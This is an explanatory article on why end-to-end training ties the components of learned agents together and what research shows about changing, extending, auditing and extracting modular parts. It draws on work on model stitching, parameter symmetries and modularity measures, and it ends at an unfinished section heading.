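# Training learned agents whose components can be changed, extended and audited separately

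## What does it mean for the components of a learned agent to be separate?

A learned agent is a program that takes in observations, chooses actions, and gets most of its behaviour from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include game-playing programs, robot controllers and assistants built on language models. Most learned agents do several jobs at once. A robot that carries parcels around a warehouse, for example, has a perception part that turns the camera image into a description of where the shelves, people and parcels are. Its planner turns that description into the next point to head for, and its action part turns that point into motor commands. Each part is a component, with its own inputs, outputs and intended role. An interface is what one component passes to another, and both interfaces in this robot are lists of numbers.

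A robot's owner may want a better camera system, a new skill, or an assurance that the planner will never route the robot through a crowd. In each case, it would be convenient to change, add or inspect one component and leave the others alone. Whether the owner can do this depends largely on how the robot learned.

### How training adjusts a component

Suppose each component is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. For instance, the loss could measure how far the robot's motor command was from the one a human operator gave in the same situation. For each parameter, the gradient gives how much the loss would change if that parameter alone increased slightly. The training program moves each parameter slightly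 in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new examples.

Backpropagation is the standard way of computing the gradient. Write $o$ for the camera image, $\theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_3$ for the parameters of the three components, and

$$x = f(o;\theta_1), \qquad z = g(x;\theta_2), \qquad a = h(z;\theta_3)$$

for the outputs of perception, planner and action part. If $L$ is the loss on the final command $a$, the chain rule of calculus gives the correction for the perception part:

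$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_1}$$

Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backwards through the action part and the planner to perception. The two middle factors depend on $\theta_3$ and $\theta_2$, so how perception changes depends on how the other two components currently behave.

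Often nobody can supply the right motor command. Reinforcement learning makes do with a reward, a number that the agent receives for what it does: say, one point when a parcel arrives. The agent's rule for getting from observations to actions is its policy, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i} \gamma^i R(s_i, a_i)\Big],$$

where $R(s_i,a_i)$ is the reward for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. Since rewards tend to come late, many methods also learn a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward will follow from here. A value estimate for one particular action in one state is a Q-value.

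If the robot drops a parcel after two hundred decisions, most of those decisions were probably fine. Credit assignment is working out which of them to blame, and so what to change. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates a point about problem solving with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who learns only whether the door opens would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the average falls to about five hundred. A single reward at the end of a delivery is like learning only whether the door opens, while a separate signal for each component would be like hearing the clicks.

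End-to-end training adjusts all components together to improve one final loss or reward. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) calls it the standard practice for obtaining a policy, and treats the resulting policy as two components. An encoder turns raw pixels into a list of numbers, and a controller turns that list into an action. In the warehouse robot, the encoder would be the perception part, and the controller would be the planner and action part together.

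### Three abilities and a test for each

**Changing** means replacing one component and keeping the rest. The test is to swap the component and measure the whole agent, because a component that works well in one agent may not work in another. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, ran this test on LunarLander, a game in which the agent must land a craft on a platform. Agents trained end to end scored 221 on average. They then joined the encoder of one agent to the controller of another. Even when both agents had learned the same task against the same white background, and differed only in the random choices made during training, the joined agent scored −413. The encoder's output was the right length for the controller, but the same numbers represented different things in the two agents.

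The same researchers then used matched pairs of frames to estimate a linear translation from one agent's numbers to the other's, and inserted it where the components join. That raised the LunarLander score to 19, still far short of 221. In CarRacing, a driving game, the equivalent repair raised the score from 175 to 822, which they describe as comparable to end-to-end agents. They suspect that small mismatches hurt performance more in landing than in driving. A claim that a component is replaceable therefore needs to specify the task and how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

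**Extending** means adding a component, such as one that reads door signs, while the agent keeps what it could already do. The tester scores the agent on its old tasks before and after the addition. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test, though it added a task rather than a component. Small agents learned one task (action A, then C), moved on to a second that needed different actions (B, then D), and then returned to the first. To get back to its old standard on the first task, an agent using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, needed more than ten times as much experience as an agent using the cloned Vickrey society (CVS), in which a separate component bids for each action and learns from its own gains and losses. A variant of PPO with a separate network for every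 action recovered about as fast as CVS.

**Auditing** means learning something true about the agent by examining one component. To test an audit, the inspector writes down what the finding implies for the agent's behaviour, then runs the assembled agent and compares. Suppose an inspector finds that the robot's perception component overestimates every distance by ten per cent, and predicts that the robot will bump into shelves. The robot never touches a shelf, because the planner trained alongside this perception component and learned to stop early. The prediction was wrong even though the finding about the component was correct. Components that come to rely on one another's particular behaviour in this way have co-adapted.

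An audit of one component can also mislead when that component has improved. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, drawing on experience at Google, point out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that improving one model in a group whose outputs are combined can make the combined result less accurate. For example, suppose three classifiers vote on a hundred images, and each is wrong on twenty, with no two wrong on the same image. The majority is then always right. If one classifier is retrained so that it errs on only ten images, but a second classifier also gets those ten wrong, the retrained classifier's accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent while the accuracy of the vote falls from 100 to 90 per cent.

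An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. The PPO variant with separate networks did well when it returned to its old task, but it did worse than CVS on a problem in which the agent already knew a sequence of three actions and only the last one had to change. The variant unlearned the first two actions, which were correct, and then learned them again, so separate networks did not protect correct decisions when a nearby one was corrected. These problems were deliberately tiny, and Chang and colleagues say that nobody yet has a theory of when separate networks matter more and when separate training signals do. The stitched driving agents pass the changing test once the translation is in place, but an auditor who looks at the interface still finds a list of unlabelled numbers.

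### Why separate boxes in a diagram do not suffice

The networks in that PPO variant shared no parameters, but the learning rule still linked their training. PPO turns the networks' scores into probabilities that must add up to one, so raising the probability of one action lowers the others, and each network's update depends on the scores of all of them.

Chang and colleagues use this case to distinguish two properties. Static modularity means that, at a given moment, someone could alter one component without having to alter another to compensate. Dynamic modularity means that the components stay independent after a learning update, which requires the signals that change them to be independent too. Their example is a taqueria where Colette heats the tortillas, Remy adds the meat and Alfredo wraps the burritos. Customers fall ill from the meat and leave angry reviews. The cooks have separate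 jobs, so the kitchen has static modularity, but if the reviews make Colette stop heating tortillas, it lacks dynamic modularity. The researchers also derive a formal criterion that a person can check before training by inspecting the learning rule.

One component can also depend on another through the interface between them. In *R3L*, the controller reads each camera frame by its similarity to a set of reference frames. These frames stay the same, but the encoder that converts them into numbers keeps learning, so their encodings change while the controller is using them. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes the controller in this set-up as having to track a moving target. Both works average the encodings over time so that they change slowly, which makes the dependence easier to handle but does not remove it.

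Full independence may be the wrong goal. Chang and colleagues' guarantee covers only a single update. Over many updates, even CVS components come to depend on one another, which the researchers expect because the parts of an agent should learn to work together. It is more useful to ask what kind of dependence builds up and how fast.

### What software modules have that learned components lack

Long before neural networks became common, Simon argued that complex systems that last tend to consist of parts that are stable on their own. In his parable, one watchmaker builds from subassemblies of ten pieces and loses little work when the telephone interrupts him. His rival's unfinished watch falls apart at each interruption, so he has to start over. If the chance of interruption is one in a hundred at each piece, the rival takes about four thousand times as long to finish a watch.

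Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts behave almost independently in the short run and, in the long run, depend on one another only in an aggregate way. His example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them. Each room settles at its own temperature within a few hours, but the rooms take days to reach the same temperature. Once a room has settled, a single temperature is enough to describe its effect on the rest of the building. For the warehouse robot, the equivalent would be a planner that depends on perception only through a few stable facts, such as where the shelves are, and not on any quirks of the perception component.

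Parnas (1971), in *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed that where a designer draws the boundaries between modules matters as much as having them. He took a small program that builds an alphabetical index from lines of text and divided it in two ways. The first division followed the order of processing, with modules for reading the lines, rearranging them, sorting them and printing them. In the second, each module hid a design decision from the others, a principle called information hiding. Changing how characters are stored in memory meant altering every module in the first version but only one in the second. Parnas added that the two versions could be identical once assembled into a running program, and still differ in the descriptions people use to understand and change it. A trained network usually has no such description apart from its parameters, which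 are the runnable form.

The second version of the index program also came with a specification. For each function of the module that stores the lines, Parnas listed the possible values, the starting values, the inputs and the effect, including which error routine runs if a requested line does not exist. A programmer who has never seen the code could write a replacement from the specification, and somebody else could test it.

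*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes statement specifications, which describe what a task should accomplish, from solution specifications, which describe how to verify the result. "Solve $x^3 - x = 0$" does both, because anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. Components built on language models usually get their instructions in ordinary prose, which is ambiguous about both the task and how to verify the result. Fixing the format helps only a little, since it governs the form of an output more than its meaning. In the LunarLander swap, for example, the format matched perfectly and the craft still crashed. Stoica and colleagues recall that the door of one early Ford Model K would not fit another without adjustment, and two agents that differ only in their random seed are in a similar situation.

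The specification is usually missing because nobody knows how to write it. Sculley and colleagues observe that people turn to machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic. Nobody can define a parcel pixel by pixel, for example. A partial substitute is possible, and Stoica and colleagues count a reward model, a network trained to score outputs, as a weak form of solution specification. The robot as a whole has a check of roughly this kind, because anyone can see whether the parcel arrived, but the list of numbers between perception and planner has no check unless the designers invent one.

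## Why does end-to-end training tie components together?

A network with two components, each with one adjustable number, is enough to show the problem. The first component multiplies the input $x$ by $a$ and passes on $z = ax$. The second multiplies $z$ by $b$, so the output is $bax$. Suppose the correct output is always $6x$. One training run ends with $a=2$ and $b=3$, and another with $a=1$ and $b=6$. Both networks are correct for every $x$. But combining $a$ from the first run with $b$ from the second gives $12x$, twice the correct output, and the opposite swap gives $3x$.

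To see how training produces such pairs, take half the squared error as the loss:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(bax - 6x)^2$$

The gradients for the two numbers are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (ba-6)\,b\,x^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (ba-6)\,a\,x^2.$$

The gradient for $a$ contains $b$ twice, once inside the error and once as a multiplier. Suppose $x=1$ and $a=1$. If $b=3$, the gradient is $-9$ and training raises $a$. If $b=-1$, the gradient is $+7$ and training lowers $a$. If $b=0$, the gradient is zero and $a$ does not change, however wrong the output is. So the state of one component can stop or reverse the other's correction.

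The loss in the example depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their product, so it leaves $z$, the number at the interface, undetermined. In one run $z$ is $2x$ and in the other it is $x$, and no amount of extra data would favour either. The result depends on the starting values of $a$ and $b$. If the training steps are very small, each one changes $a^2$ and $b^2$ by the same amount, so $a^2-b^2$ stays constant. A run that starts at $a=0$ and $b\approx 2.24$ ends at $a=2$, $b=3$, while a run that starts at $a=0$ and $b\approx 5.92$ ends at $a=1$, $b=6$. Programmers usually draw the starting values at random, so what $z$ represents is usually random too.

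### The same freedom in larger networks

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the general form of this freedom. Let two neighbouring layers multiply their inputs by the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and let $g$ be any invertible matrix. Then

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2\, g^{-1})(g\, W_1)\,x.$$

The matrix $g$ can rotate, stretch or mix the numbers passed between the layers, and $g^{-1}$ undoes the change before it reaches the output. In the small example, $g$ is the factor of 2 by which the two runs differ.

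Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, which removes part of the freedom. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the freedom that remains with such functions. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change what the network computes, and neither does reordering the neurons in a layer. Attention, the operation that language models use to relate words to one another, keeps a matrix-sized freedom. Zhao and colleagues show that two of its weight matrices can change together without affecting the result. They also point out that a large network inherits the freedoms of every smaller network inside it.

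### A diagram suggests a role but training does not assign it

Suppose an engineer intended $a$ to double its input and $b$ to triple it. The runs that ended at $a=2$, $b=3$ and at $a=1$, $b=6$ both have a loss of zero, but only the first matches the plan. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, makes the same point about large systems. Nothing in end-to-end training makes a module designed for vision, memory or planning learn that job, or only that job. He adds that it is hard even to check whether it did.

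*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether trained components do the jobs they are named for. It studied neural module networks, which answer a question by running a short program made of trained components. To test the sentence "all the dogs are black" against a picture, the program should find the dogs, filter out the black ones, count both groups and compare the counts. The researchers trained the components only on whether the final answer was right. They then had people mark what each component should have produced, for 536 examples with pictures and 215 with passages of text. The components' outputs did not match their named jobs, even when the researchers supplied the correct program. In one case the network correctly answered "false", but its "find" component had missed one of the dogs because finding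 and filtering had merged into a single step. A person reading the program would have misunderstood how the network reached its answer.

Which component learns a job depends partly on what the neighbouring components can do. Subramanian and colleagues compared several ways of building the "count" component. If it had access to the image features, it could learn to do some of the finding and filtering itself, and the components meant for those jobs received poor feedback. A version that only added up the probabilities it received could not take over their work, but it counted badly. For example, twenty boxes that each had a 5 per cent chance of being a dog added up to one dog. Leaving out a component also shifted its work to another. In questions about American football reports, when a program had no component for choosing the longest touchdown, "find" had to pick out the longest one instead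 of finding them all.

Restricting what components could do and training some of them on their intermediate outputs made them behave much more as their names suggest, with little loss of accuracy. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review of systems that answer questions about images, notes that a restricted component has less capacity to learn and that training on intermediate outputs requires people to label more data. The review also mentions a network whose components mostly performed their intended functions, except for one that had become a preprocessing step.

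### When the dependence stops learning

Glasmachers tested whether components trained together could prevent one another from learning at all. His basic component had 94 parameters. It received one of ten symbols, encoded it in four units and had to reproduce it as output. A single component learned this easily. He then connected several in a chain that had to return the original symbol. Each extra component multiplied the training effort by about ten. With five components and fewer than 500 parameters in total, 8 of 10 runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

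He next put the same components on top of a classifier for handwritten digits, which was about 99.3 per cent accurate on its own. With one added component, training took much longer and accuracy was nearly 99 per cent. With two, only 3 of 10 runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with three, only one did. With four, the network learned nothing, and its parameters stayed close to their starting values. When the classifier started with well-tuned image filters, training left them intact, but the network with four added components still did not learn.

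A chain of multiplications illustrates how untrained components can hold back each other's training. If five numbers in a row multiply the input, the gradient for any one of them contains the product of the other four. When each starts at 0.1, that product is 0.0001. Glasmachers gives a more general explanation. The gradient for a component depends on every component in the forward pass, and again on all the later ones in the backward pass, so while none of them works, none is likely to get a useful correction.

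In his last experiment, a small agent had to plan five robot moves in advance. A world model predicted where each move would lead, and an action selector used those predictions to choose moves. The selector depended on an accurate world model, and the world model depended on the selector to send the robot to the places that mattered. Training the two together succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot ended up turning on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. Either component learned easily when the other already worked. Training the world model first, on random moves, and then the selector solved the problem.

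Glasmachers did not present this as a general method, because random moves often explore inefficiently. He wrote that he knew of no way to train components in isolation that could replace end-to-end training across many tasks, and he called his own test problems somewhat contrived.

### A final answer with too little information

Besides long chains, another obstacle is that the final answer can contain almost no usable information about the steps that lead to it. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) gives an example in which the input is a set of $k$ small images, each showing one line. An upward-sloping line counts as $+1$ and a downward-sloping line as $-1$, and the target is the product of all $k$ values. One network gives each image a score, and another combines the scores into an answer.

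The researchers trained this pair in two ways. In the end-to-end version, the only feedback was whether the product was right. In the decomposed version, the scoring network also learned from the correct slope of each line. The decomposed version quickly found a good solution for every $k$ they report. End-to-end training worked with one or two images but failed completely with three or more, even though it ran for 20,000 steps, compared with 2,500 for the decomposed version.

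The product gives no information about one line's slope unless the network can already determine the others. If the product for three images is $+1$ and two of the slopes are unknown, the third line is as likely to go up as down. An untrained scoring network can't yet determine any of the slopes, so the corrections it receives are mostly noise.

To put a figure on this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked how much the gradient would change if the hidden rule for labelling a single image were different. If the gradient is nearly the same whatever the rule is, then following it cannot reveal the rule. For an idealised version of the task, in which each image is a list of $d$ random numbers, they proved that the variance of the gradient across possible rules is at most

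$$G(\mathbf{w})^2 \cdot O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{d}}\right)^{k}.$$

Here $G(\mathbf{w})$ bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters $\mathbf{w}$. The images had $28 \times 28$ pixels, so $d$ is 784, the fraction is small, and the signal shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. In the experiment, the signal measured at the start of training was extremely weak compared with the noise with three or more images.

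The bound applies to any differentiable network, so a better architecture is not an obvious solution. The researchers also rule out a poor local minimum as the explanation. But the product of several signs is an extreme task, because getting one more slope right doesn't improve the answer unless the rest are right too. By contrast, a warehouse robot that sees slightly better will probably deliver slightly more parcels even before its planner improves, so the final reward contains information about perception.

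### What end-to-end training offers in return

Despite these failures, end-to-end backpropagation is the de facto standard, according to *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation* (Duan and Príncipe, 2021), a survey of methods that train blocks of a network with local losses instead. It became the standard for good reasons. Every update serves the final goal, whereas a component trained on its own objective may become good at something the agent does not need. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that end-to-end training needs fewer labels and less prior knowledge, since nobody has to specify what the intermediate results should be. Their own decomposed version, for example, required them to know the slope of every line.

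End-to-end training also lets components make up for one another's limits. Suppose a hardware restriction holds $a$ at 1.5 in the two-number network. End-to-end training then moves $b$ to 4, and the output is $6x$ as required. If an engineer had fixed the roles in advance, with $a$ doubling and $b$ tripling, the output would be only $4.5x$. This compensation makes the whole network accurate, but it also makes a component hard to reuse elsewhere.

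Components trained separately can also depend on each other. Developers of dialogue systems, such as programs for booking a restaurant table, traditionally built a pipeline and trained each component by itself. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), this took a lot of handcrafting and expensive annotated data for every component. Users judged the system as a whole, so it was hard to tell which component had caused a good or bad result. When developers changed one component, they also had to adapt all the later ones. The survey says researchers turned to end-to-end training because of these drawbacks, though it notes that the newer systems needed huge amounts of data.

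### What newer networks have fixed

Much of the trouble with long chains has since gone away. One reason is the residual connection, which adds a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$$

In the two-number network, this changes the output to $(1+b)(1+a)x$, and the multiplier in the gradient for $a$ becomes $1+b$. With five such components whose numbers all start at 0.1, the product of the other four factors is about 1.46 instead of 0.0001. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) credits these shortcuts with making networks of hundreds or even thousands of layers trainable. Normalisation also helps by rescaling the numbers inside a network to a standard range. *On residual network depth* (2025) explains that this stabilises training and keeps the numbers from exploding across many layers, and that careful scaling of the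 starting weights can sometimes do the same. According to *ANCRe* (2026), residual connections and normalisation together have made deeper language models possible.

Agents have benefited too. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained simulated robots to reach goals using networks of up to 1,024 layers, where two to five had been usual in reinforcement learning. On one task, where a humanoid had to reach a target and stay near it, the humanoid spent about 13 of 1,000 time steps near the target with four layers and about 649 with 64 layers. The paper found that the full gain required residual connections, layer normalisation and a smooth activation function called Swish.

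The gain also depended on the learning method. Wang and colleagues used contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains the agent to identify future states from the same attempt as its current state and action. Three standard methods that learn value estimates from their own later estimates gained nothing from more than four layers. At 1,024 layers, the loss of the network that chooses actions exploded at the start of training, so the researchers kept that network at 512. The result shows that depth is manageable, but because the layers had no separate roles, it does not show what happens when a planner and a world model have to learn from each other's errors.

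Pretraining, or training a network on a large general dataset before the task at hand, also helps by supplying a component whose output is already informative, much as the slope labels did for Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Glasmachers thought it far more efficient to start from a pretrained vision network than to train one from sparse rewards. But in his digit experiment, even a well-tuned classifier could not make up for four untrained components on top of it.

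### Why the interface is still undetermined

None of these techniques specifies what the numbers at an interface should mean. With residual connections, the two-number network has to satisfy $(1+a)(1+b)=6$. Two solutions are $a=1$, $b=2$ and $a=0$, $b=5$, but combining $a$ from the first with $b$ from the second gives $12x$ again. Residual connections do make neighbouring layers share a code, because each layer adds its result to the numbers it received, but two networks trained separately can still end up with different codes. Normalisation even adds some freedom in the choice of weights. Zhao and colleagues show that multiplying all the weights that feed a normalised layer by a positive number leaves its output unchanged.

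Experiments are consistent with the algebra. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) describes training pairs of identical image classifiers on the same data, then estimating a map between their internal numbers so that parts of one could work with parts of the other. Earlier researchers had found that a rotation or another simple linear map is often enough. This paper estimates a rotation from 1,024 sample images, in many cases without specifying which points in the two networks correspond. This suggests that the two networks had learned much the same thing and differed mainly in how they represented it.

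Large-scale pretraining does not appear to make different models represent information in the same way. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) joined parts of different pretrained vision models by first converting their internal representations to a shared space. With one version of the conversion, the joined models averaged 95.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten image categories, and 50.1 per cent on ImageNet, which has a thousand.

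A conversion can also look better than it is. When Ricciardi and colleagues compared how two game-playing agents encoded matching frames, the average similarity was between 0.23 and 0.30, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Fitting a linear map raised this to between 0.92 and 0.99. But the joined LunarLander agents scored far below agents trained end to end, so close agreement at the interface did not guarantee that the controller would behave properly.

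Two runs that start from the same pretrained network begin with the same code, but in the two-number network this helps only until one of them learns something new. Suppose both start from $a=2$, $b=3$, and one continues training because its target has changed to $8x$. Raising $b$ to 4 and leaving $a$ alone would be enough, but gradient descent in small steps changes both numbers and ends at $a\approx 2.43$ and $b\approx 3.30$. If the engineer puts the new $a$ in front of the old $b$, the output is about $7.28x$, which is wrong for both the old task and the new one.

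## Do networks trained as a whole become modular on their own?

A network trained end to end might develop separable parts even though the training does not assign roles to them. If so, an engineer could train the whole agent on its final reward, find the parts afterwards (perhaps including one that represents the agent's goals), and change or audit them one at a time.

"Modular" can mean two things. A network has structural modularity if its neurons form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It has functional modularity if a group of neurons or weights does one identifiable job, and the network uses that same group wherever the job comes up. A network can have either kind without the other. For example, two tightly connected groups could each do half the work of recognising shelves and half the work of recognising people, which would be structural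 modularity without functional modularity. The reverse is also possible, because the weights that recognise people could be scattered across the network and still do nothing else.

### Measuring structure from the connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a trained network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the strength of the line between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. An algorithm divides the neurons into $k$ groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, looking for a division with a low normalised cut, or n-cut:

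$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the lines that leave group $i$. The volume $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all lines at the group's neurons, counting lines inside the group twice, once for each end. Suppose a network splits into two groups, where the lines inside each group have total strength 9 and the lines between the groups have total strength 2. Each volume is $18+2=20$, so the n-cut is $2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2$. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.1, so on average a tenth of the connection strength at a group's neurons leads outside the group.

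Uneven weights can make a network look clustered even if their arrangement is random. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer of small image classifiers and measured the n-cut again. They had first pruned the classifiers, removing 90 per cent of the weights during the last part of training. One set of ten networks learned to classify handwritten digits with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. All ten had a lower n-cut than every one of 320 shuffled copies.

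The difference was reliable but small. With ten groups, the average n-cut was 6.69 for the trained networks and 7.42 for the shuffled ones. So about 67 per cent of a typical group's connection strength led outside the group, compared with 74 per cent after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper that used the same measure, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

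Larger networks gave mixed results. Six networks trained on ImageNet were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but a mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 was usually more clusterable than its shuffled copies only with both dropout and pruning. Filan and colleagues also added a penalty that encourages clustering. In small pruned networks, it lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 and accuracy from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent. Without pruning, it also lowered the n-cut, but shuffling the weights lowered it further, so the improvement came from the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement.

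### Measuring function by removing weights

The n-cut depends only on the weights, so it can't show what any group does. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead start with a job and look for the weights that do it. They freeze a trained network and give every weight a switch. They then train only the switches, so that the network still does the job with as few weights as possible. Each switch must end up fully on or fully off, because a switch that could rescale a weight might create a new function instead of revealing an existing one. The final pattern of switches is a mask for that job.

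The researchers used masks to test for specialisation, where different jobs use different weights, and for reuse, where the same job uses the same weights each time. In the specialisation test, a network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. The masks for the two jobs shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in the middle. With only the addition weights left on, a simple feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. This indicates some specialisation, but the researchers doubt that it is enough to stop one job from interfering with the other.

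The networks mostly failed to reuse components. In the simplest test, a network received four numbers and had to output $a+b$ and $c+d$, so it could have used one adding component for both sums. Instead, both a feedforward network and a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, learned addition separately for each sum. When the researchers removed the weights that the first sum needed, the feedforward network's accuracy fell to 20 per cent on that sum and stayed at 94 per cent on the second. For the recurrent network, the figures were 2 and 100 per cent.

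Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle. To reuse one adder, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same encoding and send each result to the right place. An ordinary network can route data only through its weights, which also transform the data.

If a network has duplicate components, such as two adders, an engineer could remove one and leave the other working. But fixing an error in one would leave the same error in the other, and an auditor would have to find and examine both.

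### When the architecture supplies the components

If routing is the obstacle, designers could build separate components and a router into the network, then let end-to-end training decide which component does what. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial data for which they knew the correct division of labour. Each example came with a code that selected a rule. For instance, the input $(1,2)$ might require the answer 3 under an addition rule and 2 under a multiplication rule. The network had exactly one component per rule, and its output was a weighted sum,

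$$\hat{y} = \sum_{m} p_m\, \hat{y}_m,$$

where $\hat{y}_m$ is the answer from component $m$ and $p_m$ is its share of the final answer.

The researchers compared four designs. The first was a single large network. The second learned the shares from the whole input, and the third learned them from the rule code alone, so that the numbers could not affect them. In the fourth, the researchers set the shares by hand so that each rule always went to its own component.

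The hand-set division ranked best across the experiments. Components with learned routing only slightly outperformed the single network. Correct specialisation helped a great deal with many rules but little with few, so learned routing fell furthest behind the hand-set division when there were many rules. Learned routing could also collapse. In one example, one component never became active and another handled two rules, so an engineer who replaced the second component would change how both rules were handled.

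Mittal and colleagues tested learned routing under favourable conditions, with unlimited data, the right number of components and an explicit code for the rule, which a warehouse robot's camera images don't contain.

### Changing goals and the cost of connections

Evolution also works without a designer, yet living things have distinct organs. One hypothesis, called modularly varying goals, is that modular systems evolve when the environment's demands change one part at a time. If the climate changes but the terrain does not, a species can adapt with fewer genetic changes when separate genes control body temperature and movement.

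Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested the idea in 2005 with simulated evolution, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that perform best. In one task, small neural networks had to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of a tiny image. The goal alternated between detecting a pattern on both sides and detecting one on either side, so the two sub-goals stayed the same and only their combination changed. According to a summary of the simulations in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007), constant goals usually produced non-modular networks, while varying goals produced one module for each sub-goal. After each switch, evolution quickly rewired the connections between the modules. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) adds that varying goals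 can make evolution much faster, and offers a simple mathematical model of why.

Other simulations have not shown the effect. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) reports that modularity did not increase in simulated gene networks with alternating targets, under any combination of parameters. The researchers suspected that this was because the whole target changed each time, but alternating only half of the target did not increase modularity either. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) proposes instead that modularity can evolve when an organism has to acquire a new pattern of gene activity while preserving its old ones, because modularity keeps the patterns from obstructing one another. On this account, the environment does not need to keep changing.

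It is unclear whether either explanation applies to networks trained by gradient descent. Evolution can keep a mutation that changes only one part, whereas gradient descent changes every parameter that affects the error, as it did in the two-number network. Filan and colleagues ran a related test on gradient-trained networks, but they varied the structure of the task and kept the goal constant. Their networks saw two digits side by side. Networks trained to add two different digits, which can be processed separately, were more clusterable relative to shuffled copies than networks that saw the same digit in both halves, but their n-cut was no lower.

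Biologists have also proposed that modularity arises because connections use resources. In gradient training, a developer can discourage connections in the same way by adding a penalty on weights to the loss.

### Extracting components after training

Shi, Ouyang and Qian tested such a penalty in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (2026). Their main network received two seven-bit numbers, $a$ and $b$, and had to simultaneously output the last seven bits of $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. The penalty grew with the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

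After training, the researchers switched off one weight at a time and measured how much each of the five outputs changed. For each output, they kept the weights with the largest effect, at most about a quarter of those in each layer, and set the rest to zero. With a strong penalty, far fewer weights had a measurable effect, and the smallest component extracted for $a(a+b)$ kept only about 1 per cent of the weights. The extracted components kept most of their accuracy on their own task but lost accuracy on the others. Specialisation was strongest in the last hidden layer, while the first layer still served several tasks.

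The researchers then rebuilt $a(a+b)$ without retraining. In one version, the adder computed $a+b$ and passed the result to the multiplier, along with $a$. In the other, the adder added $a^2$ and $ab$. At the two strongest penalties reported for this test, both versions matched or exceeded the original network's accuracy on $a(a+b)$.

These components fitted together, unlike the LunarLander components, because they had a defined interface. Each one received and produced ordinary binary numbers, a format set by the training data. The experiment therefore supports reuse across a defined interface, but it doesn't show that a network can be cut at a hidden layer and the pieces connected to something else.

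Shi and colleagues also compared extraction with training five separate networks, one for each task. Their estimate of the training effort was 4.78 times as high for separate training as for joint training plus extraction. The estimate multiplies the numbers of parameters, examples and passes through the data, then adds a count for extraction that is on a different scale, so it measures neither computing operations nor time. The separate networks were more accurate. They got 86.8 per cent of bits right, compared with 76.4 per cent for the joint network, while random guessing would get 50 per cent. The extracted components kept about 95 per cent of the joint network's accuracy.

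### How faithful are the extracted parts?

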